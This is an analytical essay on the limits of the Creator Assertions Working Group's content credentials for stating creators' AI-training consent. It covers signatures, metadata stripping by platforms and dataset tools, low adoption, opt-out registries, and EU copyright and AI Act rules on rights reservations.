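# Criticisms and limits of the Creator Assertions Working Group's content credentials for creator consent

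## What can a creator declare in a content credential, and on whose behalf?

The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) writes specifications that let photographers, musicians, publishers and other creators attach their name to a digital file and state whether AI developers may train on it. The specifications extend Content Credentials, which are signed data showing where a media file came from and how people or software changed it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) writes the standard behind Content Credentials, and the Adobe-led Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) promotes them and maintains open-source tools for them. CAWG started in early 2024. It joined the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), a standards body for digital identity, in March 2025, as CAWG co-chairs Scott Perry and Eric Scouten explain in *C2PA & CAWG* (2025).

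AI developers have trained many models on material from websites, often without its creators' permission. A statement inside the file would at least let creators say yes or no in a form that software can read. Critics doubt that this amounts to consent. They argue that the statement is easily lost, that few developers have to follow it, that it cannot show who is entitled to consent, and that it may expose creators or tie them to Adobe. How much the statement can show about entitlement depends on what is in the file and who signed it.

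### Manifests and signatures

Software that supports the C2PA standard attaches a manifest to a file. The manifest contains assertions, each of which is a single statement, such as an edit record, a thumbnail, a name or a training preference. Every manifest must include an assertion called the hard binding, which holds a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the bytes of the file's content. The manifest also contains a claim, which lists the assertions and describes the program or device that built the manifest. The vendor of that program or device signs the claim. If someone later retouches the picture or rewrites an assertion, the hashes no longer match, and checking software can report it.

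So the basic signature belongs to a camera maker or a software company, not the photographer. C2PA has focused on this "machine" identity since version 2.0 of its standard. C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* refers implementers to CAWG's specifications for naming people and organisations.

### The training assertion

C2PA itself used to define the assertion about AI training, but dropped it from version 2.0, and the Creator Assertions Working Group took on republishing it. On a W3C mailing list, Laurent Le Meur, who was working on another way to opt out, warned that the omission might make C2PA look uninterested in opt-outs. Rosenthol (2024), who works at Adobe, replied that only the group in charge had changed: "Everything remains the same technically". That was nearly true, but the labels' prefix changed from "c2pa." to "cawg.", so software that looks only for the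 old labels will miss the new ones. C2PA (2026) also now disclaims any text and data mining assertion of its own.

DIF ratified version 1.1 of the training assertion in May 2025. CAWG's specifications have since reached version 1.3, but the main changes DIF listed in its August 2026 newsletter concern identity. CAI's current developer guide, *Writing assertions and actions*, still lists the same four uses and three values as the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Training and Data Mining Assertion* (2024).

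The three values are "allowed", "notAllowed" and "constrained". "Constrained" means that permission is conditional, and the creator can add details in a text field by naming a licence, linking to a policy or writing a sentence in her own words. If she adds nothing and no other information is available, anyone reading the file must treat "constrained" as "notAllowed".

Suppose a wildlife photographer is happy for researchers to train species classifiers on her pictures but does not want an image generator to learn from them. Her settings might look like this:

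| Entry | What it covers | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| cawg.ai_training | Training non-generative models, such as classifiers and object detectors | allowed |
| cawg.ai_generative_training | Training a model that could generate new works | notAllowed |
| cawg.data_mining | Extracting text or data to find patterns, trends and correlations | constrained, with no explanation |
| cawg.ai_inference | Feeding the file to an already trained model to get a result | left out |

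The creator allows a laboratory to use her work to build a bird classifier, but not a company to use it to build an image generator. On the plain wording, she also refuses permission to the developer of a general chatbot that can draw, because the entry on generative training covers any model that could generate works. Data mining is not allowed either, because she marked it as constrained without explaining the constraint.

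An artist who refuses generative training has not also refused inference, which is the use of her work as input to a finished model. The schema makes every entry optional and sets no default for a missing one. If she leaves out the inference entry, nothing in the file indicates whether someone may upload her picture of a heron to an image generator and ask for ten more in the same style. Many artists would care about that use at least as much as about training. She can refuse it, but she has to know that it needs its own entry.

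### Whose signature covers the preference?

CAWG's identity assertion adds a second signature to the manifest, on behalf of a named person or organisation. Under the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024), the software first writes the other assertions, then lists the ones the named person wants to vouch for, with the location and hash of each. The holder of the person's credential signs that list. For most individuals, the holder is an identity claims aggregator, a service that checks their accounts or documents and signs for them. The software puts the signed list into the manifest as the identity assertion, and the vendor's signature then covers the whole package.

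Only the hard binding has to be on the list. The photographer's name is attached to her refusal only if the training assertion is listed too. Otherwise her name is attached only to the picture, even though the same package contains the refusal.

This is easy to get wrong in practice. The sample identity assertion in the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI)'s programming guide, *Using the CAWG identity assertion*, lists only the hard binding. CAI's software also separates "created" assertions, which it attributes to the signer of the manifest, from "gathered" ones, which come from elsewhere in the workflow. According to CAI, developers commonly configure the training preference as gathered, and gathered is the default for everything except the hard binding. That is sensible, because a software company should not have to vouch for its customer's wishes. But if the identity assertion also follows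 the sample, nobody has vouched for the customer's refusal. The vendor's signature would still expose later tampering, but it would not be evidence of who expressed the preference.

Adding one entry to the list would fix this, and the sample is only a minimal one for programmers. Still, a company assembling a dataset has to read the list, because it cannot infer that the named person chose a preference just from finding both the name and the preference in the same manifest.

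### Would a signature help?

Thomson and Eggert (2024) argued in *Expressing preferences for data use* that digital signatures and watermarks are unlikely to improve preference signals. They wrote the paper for a workshop of the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the technical development of the Internet. To check that a preference comes from someone entitled to express it, a crawler would need a way to identify such people worldwide. Legal names, account names and domain names do not reliably show who created a work and who only distributes it. Thomson and Eggert considered C2PA too narrow to solve this problem, because it relies on a small set of trusted signers and constrains how people produce and edit content. They also thought it unreasonable to demand signatures on the enormous stock of existing works, and noted that anyone who copies a work can remove its markings. In their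 view, it would be enough to carry a simple text statement both in files and in the protocols that deliver them.

This seems mostly right for refusals, since a developer who honours a forged "notAllowed" loses only one picture, and few people seem likely to forge one. But anyone can also copy the heron picture, write "allowed" into a new manifest and post it, and a developer who relies on that manifest has only a stranger's consent. A "constrained" entry needs a name too, because CAWG expects an interested developer to contact the rights holder, author or signer and ask.

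CAWG does not seem to have answered Thomson and Eggert directly, but Scouten has made a related case for signed identity. He told DIF that someone who finds his work in 2030 or 2040 should be able to attribute it to him with confidence, but a line of text cannot give them that confidence.

A signature is therefore most useful when it records a creator's consent, but only if the signer had the right to give that consent.

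### Identity is not ownership

CAWG does not claim to establish that right. It writes in its identity specification that the assertion "SHOULD NOT be construed to convey ownership", because people often transfer rights outside the digital realm. A staff photographer's employer may own the copyright to her pictures, and an illustrator may have sold the copyright to her work. Either could truthfully sign as the creator but have no right to license the work.

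The claim that someone is a work's creator may rest on the signer's own word. The identity assertion has an optional field for the named person's role, with suggested values such as creator, editor, producer and publisher, and the signer chooses the value. Dworschak (2025), co-founder of the rights-protection company Yakoa, wrote in a proposal to CAWG that the resulting statement "merits limited trust" because people certify their own role and involvement. He wanted creators to be able to present stronger credentials, such as mobile driving licences, and to show that the same person took a photograph and later edited it.

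Yakoa sells technology in this area, but its diagnosis matches the specification. The remedy would make impersonation harder, which would help with the stranger who reposts the heron. It would not help with the staff photographer, because a driving licence doesn't show the terms of her employment contract. A CAWG task force was still working on wider credentials in mid-2026.

CAWG generally answers that this was never its job. Scouten told DIF that people mistake the group for a fact-checking service, when it only supplies signals and leaves the judgement to whoever receives them. JPEG Trust, a separate standards effort with which CAWG collaborates, covers usage permissions and commercial terms. The identity specification also leaves room for some other assertion to convey ownership. CAWG shouldn't be blamed for failing to prove what it expressly disclaims, but its answer gives little help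 to a developer who finds "allowed" in a file and wants to know whether to rely on it.

A manifest can contain any number of identity assertions, so each member of a band could sign for the same recording. Early versions also let signers list the other signatures they expected alongside their own, which might have served as a crude form of joint approval. CAWG removed that feature in version 1.3. According to DIF, nobody was known to have implemented it.

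### People who never touch the file

Unlike the people whose consent has been discussed so far, performers are often absent when someone makes the file. A general exception in EU copyright law allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of content, unless rightsholders reserve their rights in machine-readable form. When the European Commission surveyed rightsholders and AI companies about which forms of reservation to recognise, AEPO-ARTIS, which represents performers, objected that the survey had missed the main problem. Once a singer's performance is part of a recording, she doesn't control the file, the website that hosts it or the metadata that anyone attaches. AEPO-ARTIS wants a central registry where performers, authors and producers could each reserve their rights without access to the file or the website.

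The objection applies to every method that depends on access to the file or the site, including CAWG's. In principle, a singer could add her own identity assertion, but only if the record company invited her to. The training assertion also has no dedicated field to show whose permission it records. If the company permits training and the singer doesn't, a bare "allowed" in the finished file looks the same as if both had agreed. A registry would avoid this problem but create another, because each entry would have to be matched to every copy of the recording, including copies with no metadata.

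In March 2026 Digital Double Technologies filed *Consent-State Verification as a Separate Interoperable Service Layer* (2026) with CAWG as a formal comment, issue 259 in the group's tracker. The company pointed out that the identity assertion concerns who created the content. Whether the person depicted currently authorises a given use is a separate question, which becomes more urgent as studios sign scans of performers and other captures of likeness. The company asked CAWG to keep the two questions apart and to consider a separate service that software could query for the current state of a person's consent. It compared this service to the online check that software uses to find out whether a website's security certificate has been revoked.

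Digital Double Technologies is promoting its own design here, but the distinction still holds, and the point about time applies to more than likenesses. A manifest records a preference as it stood at signing. If our photographer changes her mind next year, she can sign a new copy, but the old ones will keep circulating with her old preference. DIF's *Progress Report from the Creator Assertions WG* lists consent policies that change over time among the questions still open after version 1.1. A live query would solve this for software that makes one, but somebody would have to run the service for as long as the files exist.

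### Is the choice too narrow?

Another proposal in CAWG's tracker, drawing on work by CAWG member Erik Passoja, criticizes the training assertion as a binary choice with a narrow scope. It argues that creators need a standard way to state what others may do with a work, who may do it and on what conditions. The proposal would put a few simple flags in the file, each with a link to a registry that holds the detailed terms.

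The choice is not literally binary, because there are three values and a text field, and software makers can define extra entries. A crawler processing millions of images can act on "allowed" and "notAllowed", but has no standard way to interpret a sentence explaining the third value, "constrained". CAWG's own example unintentionally shows the problem, with a file that "may only be mined on days whose names end in 'y'". An English speaker would realize that this covers every day, but a program that checks only the value finds "constrained", and the cautious course is to treat that as a no. The name of the text field is also not entirely clear, because both CAWG's 2024 draft and CAI's current guide call it "constraints_info" in the explanation and "constraint_info" in the example. Custom entries have a similar weakness, because other companies' software will not be able to interpret them.

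The remaining criticisms are therefore mostly about conditions and scope. A photographer has no standard way to say that she allows training by a university but not by a company, or only for a fee, or only until 2028. None of the four uses separately covers cloning a voice or face. A language model could now read the free text and guess its meaning reasonably well, but a guess at the licence terms is a weak basis for using someone's work.

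A longer list of options also has drawbacks. Thomson and Eggert favoured something simple partly because a finer classification of uses would require an agreed language for them, possibly with help from copyright experts. Moving the detailed terms to a registry also means that the file alone no longer shows everything the creator has declared.

CAWG has started work on the criticism. According to DIF's April and May 2026 newsletters, a Consent Task Force was looking for ways to encode consent and legal claims by April, and in May the group was discussing consent to use of the asset, consent to use of an identity, and consent tied to access and purpose. The task force had published version 0.21 of a consent assertion by June, but DIF's newsletter for that month records a need for consistent definitions of "creator", "rights holder" and "subject", and a long argument over whether an organisation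 can be a creator. By August a separate task force under Passoja had split "creator" into "content creator" and "asset creator".

A consent field is of little use until its readers know which of these people's consent it records. The consent assertion is still a draft, and none of the seven repositories of specifications and guidance listed on DIF's *Creator Assertions Working Group* page is specifically for consent. For now, a creator who wants to declare something about AI is limited to the training assertion, with its four uses and three values.

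## Does the declaration reach the people who collect training data?

A training assertion can affect a dataset only if it is still in the file when someone collects the file. A picture usually passes through several companies between the photographer's computer and the dataset, and most of them have no particular reason to keep her manifest.

### From upload to dataset

Suppose the photographer signs her heron picture, marks generative training as "notAllowed" and posts it on a social media platform. Platforms generally show visitors smaller, compressed copies instead of the file she uploaded. Those copies won't have the manifest unless the platform's software is written to carry it over.

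The most direct test is The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). In October 2025 its reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it contained Content Credentials, and posted it on eight major platforms with the default settings. No platform kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was synthetic, in a description they had to click to open. Google, Meta and Microsoft all sit on C2PA's steering committee, so unfamiliarity with the standard does not explain this.

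This was a single AI-generated video, and some platforms may treat photographs better. But any platform that removes the manifest also removes the creator's refusal to allow training.

In a later test, in March 2026, the online publication Indicator found that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled all the OpenAI images and videos it tried. The result is reported in *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news media. Correct labelling doesn't show that the manifest stays in the published file, because a platform can read a manifest on upload, use it to add a label, and still publish a copy without the manifest. The label helps viewers, but someone who downloads that copy for a dataset doesn't get the creator's declaration.

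The photographer could publish on her own website instead, but websites resize pictures too. The blog post *C2PA Investigations* (2025), by a self-described fan of the standard, includes a photograph with Content Credentials that the blogger struggled to find. The smaller version displayed in the post has lost them, so readers have to click through to the larger one to get them. Many sites also send their images through a content delivery network, a set of servers that speeds up loading and often recompresses pictures. Sometimes the manifest survives this but no longer matches the picture. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) describes one such image, whose signature was still good although the bytes had changed after signing. The refusal in such a file is still readable, but software that ignores invalid manifests would miss it.

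Anyone who shares the original file also shares its manifest. But a screenshot, or a copy saved from the version a platform displays, usually has no manifest, and neither do the copies made from it.

Finally, a collector downloads one of these copies. img2dataset, a common open-source tool, downloads pictures from a list of web addresses to build a training set. According to its documentation, it downloaded the 5.8 billion pictures of LAION-5B, a public dataset, in seven days on ten machines. By default, it resizes each picture to 256 by 256 pixels and saves the result as a new JPEG. The saved copy of the heron picture would therefore lack its manifest, even if the downloaded file still had it. The tool separately records each picture's address, caption, original size and Exif data, the older metadata that stores camera details such as the date and exposure. C2PA manifests are not part of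 the Exif data, so the refusal is not in that record either.

Users can switch off the re-encoding, which leaves any manifest in the file, but no documented option reads it. The tool does skip a picture if the website sends a "noai" instruction with it, unless the user has disabled this check. A photographer who runs her own server can therefore keep her work out of a dataset built with the default settings, while one who posts on a social platform depends on the platform to send that instruction.

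This last loss looks the easiest to prevent. The tool has the whole file before it resizes anything, so a programmer could add a check for the training assertion at that point. Large AI companies may use their own software and handle metadata differently. But few files would have a manifest to check as long as platforms and websites keep removing them.

### How often does the assertion appear online?

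IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) is a monthly survey of the metadata in photographs that news publishers put online. In November 2026 it covered 7,350 images from 477 sites. About 40 of the images (0.54%) had C2PA data, up from 15 of 6,845 in July.

The training assertion is rarer still. IPTC's *CAWG Training and Data Mining Assertion* lists only one publisher out of 502 that used it, the IPTC, with four images. The count is undated, but Metawatch's published runs only began in May 2026. In the November run, IPTC (2026) lists four of the IPTC's own images with manifests, all of which failed validation for an unspecified reason.

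Publishers refuse AI training far more often in robots.txt, the file that lists which pages crawlers may fetch. The table shows the count above alongside figures from IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* and from a separate IPTC count of an older photo metadata field.

| Signal | Share of publishers |
|---|---|
| robots.txt rule against GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler | 38.1% |
| robots.txt rule against img2dataset | 12.6% |
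| Older data-mining field in photo metadata | 2.6% (14 of 547) |
| CAWG training assertion | 0.2% (1 of 502) |

The last two can also record permission, so they overstate refusals if anything. Indifference explains part of the low figures, since 50.9% of publishers blocked none of the 63 AI crawlers that the IPTC tracks. But the other half objected to at least one crawler, and almost none of them used the training assertion to do it. Convenience is probably a large part of the reason. A publisher can cover a whole website with a few lines in robots.txt, but has to sign every picture to use the assertion. (A rule in robots.txt can fail as well. The documentation for img2dataset mentions only the instructions sent with each picture, so the 12.6% who name the tool in robots.txt may be wasting their effort.)

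The survey cannot show how many assertions were stripped. IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) acknowledges that stripped metadata is hard to distinguish from metadata that a publisher never embedded. The removal of all metadata probably explains some of the missing assertions, because 377 of the 477 publishers had no IPTC metadata on any sampled image, not even a credit line. In 2018 the company IMATAG found that 80% of editorial images had no embedded metadata, and the IPTC's figure for September 2026 was 89.3%. The Washington Post, which caught the platforms stripping credentials, had credit metadata on 31% of its own images in 2019 and on none of those sampled in 2026. USA Today went from 0% to 95% over the same period, so publishers can evidently keep metadata if they want to.

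All of this is weak evidence about individual artists, because Metawatch samples only the lead pictures of up to 20 recent articles per news site. It leaves out illustrators who sell prints from a personal site or post on Instagram. Such artists might use the assertion more than newspapers do, because they can't edit the robots.txt file of a platform they don't own, or less, if they have never heard of it.

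Open Future's *Stakeholder's consultation and call for expression of interest* (2026), the European think tank's response to a European Commission survey on opt-out methods in January 2026, reported only limited adoption of the training assertion, which the survey called "C2PA TDM Assertions". Open Future considered the specification mature, well documented and able to express detailed preferences. But it also found that embedded metadata is poorly suited to web content that changes and is vulnerable to stripping once files leave "controlled environments", so the assertion is not sufficient on its own. Paul Keller, who completed the survey for Open Future, is not a disinterested judge, because he co-edits a separate vocabulary for AI preferences at the Internet Engineering Task Force, but his assessment matches the measurements.

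Open Future sees value in the assertion for files that move through managed channels, such as from a picture agency to a newspaper. That seems right, but an AI company that licenses pictures from an agency already has a contract stating what it may do with them. The creators who complain about training are mostly worried about companies that take pictures from the open web, where the assertion helps least.

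### Copies the creator does not control

In *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*, the composer Ed Newton-Rex (2024) argued that no opt-out can deal with copies of a work. A rule in robots.txt covers only websites that the creator controls, but a photograph may also appear in an advertisement on someone else's site, and a song in someone else's video. Metadata is meant to travel with the work, but Newton-Rex wrote that it is easily removed and that plain text has nowhere to put it. He also pointed to smart glasses, which can photograph a picture on a wall without accessing the file.

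Project DISCO, a technology-industry blog that opposes opt-out rules from the other side of the debate, also describes the metadata as "routinely stripped".

Newton-Rex's argument is strongest against refusals. A refusal has to survive on every copy that a collector might find, because a single copy without the manifest is enough to train on. If the heron picture is on thirty websites and the manifest survives on twenty-nine of them, a collector can still take the picture from the thirtieth. A developer who wants proof of consent needs only one copy with the manifest intact. The assertion is therefore better suited to offering work for training than to withholding it, although the critics mainly want to withhold it.

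He goes too far in concluding that opt-outs work only on websites the creator controls, because an embedded refusal travels with an intact file, unlike a robots.txt rule. But this advantage is small while so few files stay intact.

### Can a watermark lead back to the manifest?

Quinn (2025), in a presentation for the IPTC, called stripping an "obvious shortcoming" and described the CAI and C2PA's planned solution, durable Content Credentials. These keep a copy of the manifest in an online store as well as in the file. The software also hides an identifier in the pixels as an invisible watermark, or computes a fingerprint from the picture's appearance. Anyone who finds a copy without its manifest can then read the watermark, or recompute the fingerprint, and use it to look up the manifest. Unlike the hash in the hard binding, this fingerprint is meant to stay recognisable when someone resizes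 or recompresses the picture.

If it works, the photographer's refusal can be recovered even after a platform has stripped it. But that requires someone to run the store and someone to look up the refusal.

The second job falls to the collector, who has to examine every picture, most of which nobody has signed. The LAION-5B download averaged 9,500 pictures a second. A collector would have to search for watermarks or compute fingerprints at that rate, and the store would have to answer thousands of queries a second from this collector alone. A large AI company could probably afford that, especially if it could download the index and search it on its own machines. A university group using a free tool might not bother. The collector also needs access to the right detector. When the Post ran its test, OpenAI was putting invisible markers in Sora videos but did not share the tool for detecting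 them.

The stored manifest has no effect if a collector doesn't look for it. A stripped copy of the heron looks just like a picture whose creator never objected, and nothing in it prompts the collector to check. Durable credentials therefore fix accidental loss for collectors already willing to search, but give others no new reason to search.

The store that holds creators' declarations can also disappear. People submitted several million entries to a "Do Not Train" registry once run by the company Spawning. Open Future reported that by January 2026 the registry was no longer publicly accessible and did not seem to be maintained. Creators who had relied on it lost their refusals.

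### A public registry of opt-outs

A European Commission study concluded that an EU-wide registry of opt-outs would be technically feasible. It proposed a pilot with a central search tool linked to the industry or national bodies that register works (Preiss, July 2026, *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs*).

*TDM registry*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's legal blog, describes a registry for opt-outs. The rightsholder's software computes an International Standard Content Code (ISCC) from the work and creates a registry record containing the opt-out. An AI developer who has obtained a file computes its code the same way and checks it against the registry. The ISCC is an open standard, and according to the post it can match a work despite compression, cropping, minor edits or a change of format.

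Both this registry and durable credentials require the collector to look something up, but the registry has practical advantages for creators. It needs no manifest, so the photographer could register pictures she released years ago and no longer controls. She could also change her choice later by updating one record. Developers would have one official place to search instead of a separate store for each software company.

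The registry would not catch everything. Newton-Rex had already objected that content recognition misses altered versions and works contained in other works, such as the lyrics of a recorded song or a screenshot of an article. A resized photo of a heron is much easier to recognise than a cover version of a song, so photographers would probably benefit more than songwriters. Like CAWG's assertions, the registry would not decide who owns a work, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*.

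Some evidence suggests that the technology works at a useful scale. *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem* (Keller and Posth, 2026) describes CommonsDB, a Commission-funded pilot with more than 6.6 million ISCC-based declarations. Keller and Posth both have a stake in the pilot, since Keller's Open Future led it and Posth's company Liccium helped to build it. CommonsDB also covers works that are free to use, whose custodians have little reason to fear AI companies, and it has only about a thousandth as many records as LAION-5B has pictures. A registry of refusals would need far more entries and would probably attract more disputes.

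STM's *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* also objects, on behalf of academic publishers, that a registry would be expensive to build and maintain and would not settle how far AI companies will comply with the opt-outs they find. The second objection applies equally to a manifest that is still attached to the image when a developer collects it. A public registry would at least make it harder for a developer to argue that it had no practical way to find the photographer's refusal.

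## Are AI developers obliged to follow the declaration?

Suppose the heron picture reaches an AI developer with its manifest intact, and the developer's software finds generative training marked "notAllowed". CAWG cannot make the developer leave the picture out of its training data. The developer has to do so only if it has promised to honour the training assertion, or if a law makes the photographer's refusal binding.

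### What the specification can require

CAWG's specification requires readers of a declaration to treat "constrained" as "notAllowed" when it comes without an explanation. But a developer who never adopted the specification has not promised to follow this rule.

Every preference signal has this limit, including robots.txt. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is drafting a common vocabulary for AI preferences. In the draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, Keller and Thomson (2026) write that whoever receives a preference "has a choice whether to follow" it. They leave any stronger duty to laws and contracts. They add that recipients process only the kinds of signal their software supports. A developer whose software doesn't read manifests won't know that a creator has refused.

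### Who has promised to honour it?

Adobe lets creators set the preference in its Content Authenticity app, where it reads "I request that generative AI models not train on or use my content". According to Adobe's *Content Credentials generative AI training and usage preference*, last updated in September 2025, the preference had two supporters: Adobe Firefly, its own family of generative models, and Spawning, whose "Do Not Train" registry is no longer publicly accessible. Adobe therefore seems to be the only model developer that has promised to honour the assertion.

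The promise changes little about how Adobe trains its models. Adobe says it trains Firefly only on content it has permission to use, such as pictures from its agency Adobe Stock, so it would not have taken the heron from the open web anyway. The preference has more effect outside training. If someone uploads the signed heron to Firefly as a style reference, Firefly rejects it. CAWG's assertion needs a separate entry for this inference use, while Adobe's single setting sensibly covers both it and training. But Adobe Stock also rejects pictures with the preference, so a photographer has to choose between setting it and selling pictures there.

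Adobe (2024) wrote in its launch announcement that it was working towards industry-wide adoption. In Creative Bloq's *The new Content Authenticity web app launches at Adobe MAX London*, Andy Parsons, who leads the CAI, described the preference as one that "over time, we think will be respected".

The largest developers have since chosen a different signal. In late October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a robots.txt instruction that lets a website refuse AI training by all four at once. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes this as a voluntary effort for website operators and does not mention metadata in files. The instruction comes from a draft by Kevin Kelley of Anthropic that has no official status at the IETF. In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, Cooper (2026) expects that it may become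 the usual signal anyway, because all four companies have committed to supporting it by 2027.

One reason developers prefer robots.txt may be that checking it takes fewer resources. Spawning's *One Size Does Not Fit All* notes that a crawler reads robots.txt before it downloads anything else, but has to download a picture before it can check the manifest.

Voluntary promises are also easy to revise. Microsoft has let websites opt out of some AI uses with two older instructions, NoArchive and NoCache. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, sites that rely on them will lose that opt-out on 1 March 2027 unless they switch to the new signal. Site owners who don't hear about the change could lose their opt-out without knowing it.

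### The legal route in the EU

EU law could give the assertion an effect that neither CAWG nor the developers have given it. The general exception for text and data mining is Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive. Article 4(3) requires a reservation of rights to be express and made "in an appropriate manner", which for online content can mean a machine-readable one. If the photographer has validly reserved her rights, a developer who wants to mine the picture needs her permission. (Article 3 has a separate exception for scientific research by research organisations, and she cannot opt out of that one.)

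Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act also requires companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, the policy must cover identifying and following reservations made under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive. The Commission's AI Office supervises compliance and has had enforcement powers since August 2026.

Companies can use a voluntary code of practice, finalised in 2025, to show that they comply. In Measure 1.3 of its copyright chapter, signatories commit to using crawlers that follow robots.txt and to identifying and following other appropriate protocols. A protocol qualifies if an international or European standardisation organisation has adopted it. It also qualifies if it is state of the art, technically implementable, widely adopted by rightsholders and generally agreed on by stakeholders in discussions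 at EU level.

CAWG's assertion probably does not qualify yet. DIF has ratified it, but DIF is an industry body and seems unlikely to count as a standardisation organisation under the code. The assertion is also not widely adopted, since the only publisher IPTC found using it was IPTC itself. Developers who sign the code are not committed to reading creators' refusals until many creators use the assertion, but creators have little reason to sign refusals while developers ignore them. Robots.txt does not have to meet this test, because the code names it directly.

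A court could still treat "notAllowed" in a manifest as a valid reservation, even if it fails the code's test and the European Commission never lists CAWG. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the Commission accepts that the Court of Justice will ultimately decide what Article 4(3) requires. It also points out that the AI Office supervises every provider of a general-purpose model, whether or not the provider has signed the code. A developer who ignores manifests is therefore taking some legal risk, but the photographer would have to bring a case to find out how much.

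### What counts as machine-readable?

National courts have begun to rule on what counts as a valid reservation. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeal court ruled in the photographer Robert Kneschke's case against LAION, the organisation behind the LAION-5B dataset. According to the law firm Garrigues's summary of the test, a reservation is machine-readable if an automated process can detect it and act on it without human interpretation.

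A plain "notAllowed" seems to qualify as machine-readable, because it is a fixed value under a published label, and a short program can find it and skip the picture. "Constrained" with a sentence of explanation is more doubtful, because someone has to interpret what the sentence permits. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), the Amsterdam District Court had already ruled in October 2024 that reservations for online content must be machine-readable, and gave metadata as an example. That ruling also helps CAWG, although neither case concerned its assertion.

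The number of signals that a crawler has to recognise is a harder problem. In *LAION Round 2*, on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, Keller argues that automated systems cannot reliably follow reservations at scale without a shared vocabulary. LAION made a similar argument in the appeal. Keller lists at least half a dozen competing schemes, including one that the internet company Cloudflare launched in September 2025 and another from a group of mostly American publishers. CAWG's entries also do not match the IETF draft's categories exactly. The draft's "AI use" category excludes material that the user directly provides, so it would not cover someone who uploads the heron photograph to an image generator and asks for ten more. CAWG's inference entry does. A developer who converted CAWG's entries into the IETF's categories could therefore lose the photographer's refusal of this use.

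The Hamburg ruling also has a limited reach because, as Keller notes, a court can only judge particular facts against the technology of the time. As language models get better at reading ordinary text, machines may be able to act on more reservations, and some that were once too vague for a crawler might become valid.

Whether the Article 4 exception covers the training of generative models is unsettled. A Hungarian court put that question to the Court of Justice in *Like Company v Google*, which is still pending. On 3 November 2026 the Court of Justice's adviser, Advocate General Szpunar, recommended leaving the question unanswered because nothing showed that Google had trained its Gemini models on the Hungarian publisher's articles. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026) reports that two more Hungarian cases on generative AI are pending.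 If the Court of Justice decided that the exception does not cover training, developers would need another legal basis to train even on pictures without a refusal, and opting out would matter much less.

### The Commission's unfinished list

The European Commission has been trying to decide which protocols count as generally agreed under Measure 1.3. In December 2025 it opened a survey on seven candidates from a study by the EU's intellectual property office. The survey closed on 23 January 2026, after a two-week extension. The Commission planned to hold workshops next, then publish a list and review it at least every two years, as SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* explains.

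The survey listed one of the seven candidates under the wrong name, "C2PA TDM Assertions". On 22 January, the day before the deadline, C2PA pointed out that its standard contains no such assertion. Some of those who had already responded may have thought they were assessing a C2PA product, when the assertion belongs to a much smaller group.

The first workshop, on 2 June 2026, did not produce an agreement. *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?*, by CEPIC, the European association of picture agencies, describes "strong disagreement" in the consultation as a whole. The Commission then delayed the second workshop, according to *Copyright & AI*, which the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) published on the Disruptive Competition Project blog in September 2026.

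The Commission does not appear to have published its list by early December 2026. On 19 October, Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) still recorded "No agreed standard" and said that even robots.txt is not respected. The Commission is also reviewing the copyright directive, and a wider consultation on copyright and AI closed on 3 November. The review could lead to changes to the exception before a list of opt-outs has had much effect.

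### Should the list include CAWG?

CCIA, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, says no. Companies like these would have to read the assertion if the Commission listed it. Much of CCIA's case concerns problems already discussed, namely that platforms strip metadata and that a manifest does not show who owns the copyright. It also objects on privacy grounds and argues that copyright can be transferred while a manifest stays the same, so different copies of one picture could carry conflicting instructions.

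Some of these objections are less damaging than they look. CCIA is right about stripping, but its own members could fix part of the problem, since Google's YouTube was one of the platforms that discarded the credentials in The Washington Post's test. The ownership objection applies just as well to robots.txt, which CCIA supports. As Keller and Thomson note, a rule in robots.txt shows only that it came from the server, and a site full of stolen photographs can allow every crawler. Their draft also resolves conflicting instructions with the rule that a refusal overrides a permission. Applied to CAWG, this rule would sometimes exclude a picture whose new owner wants to allow training, but that seems tolerable.

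CCIA's argument about fragmentation is better. Each additional protocol gives every developer, including small European ones, more to support, and contradictory signals leave developers unsure which to follow. CCIA would rather the Commission supported the IETF's work on robots.txt. It also argues that the Commission can only facilitate an agreement and should not impose a protocol on its own. That seems right given the wording of Measure 1.3, and it is hard to call CAWG "generally agreed" after the June workshop.

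Developers can then keep a protocol off the list by disagreeing with it. CCIA complains that the Commission excluded technology trade associations from the workshops, leaving developers underrepresented. But SCL reports that the code's signatories are invited by default, so the developers with the most at stake could attend.

Organisations that represent or serve rightsholders take the other side. After the workshop, CEPIC asked the AI Office to recognise the IPTC's photo metadata as an opt-out alongside robots.txt, C2PA and the TDM Reservation Protocol, a scheme that French publishers developed for websites. CEPIC argues that recognising IPTC metadata would avoid delay because it has carried rights information inside pictures for more than 20 years. CEPIC's members license pictures for a living and would gain if more opt-outs were recognised. The 20-year figure also covers rights information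 in general, and few publishers use the data-mining field.

The IPTC told the Commission that it was well placed to help because it had created that field and had worked on the TDM Reservation Protocol, C2PA and the IETF vocabulary. It does have that experience, but it was therefore commenting on its own work.

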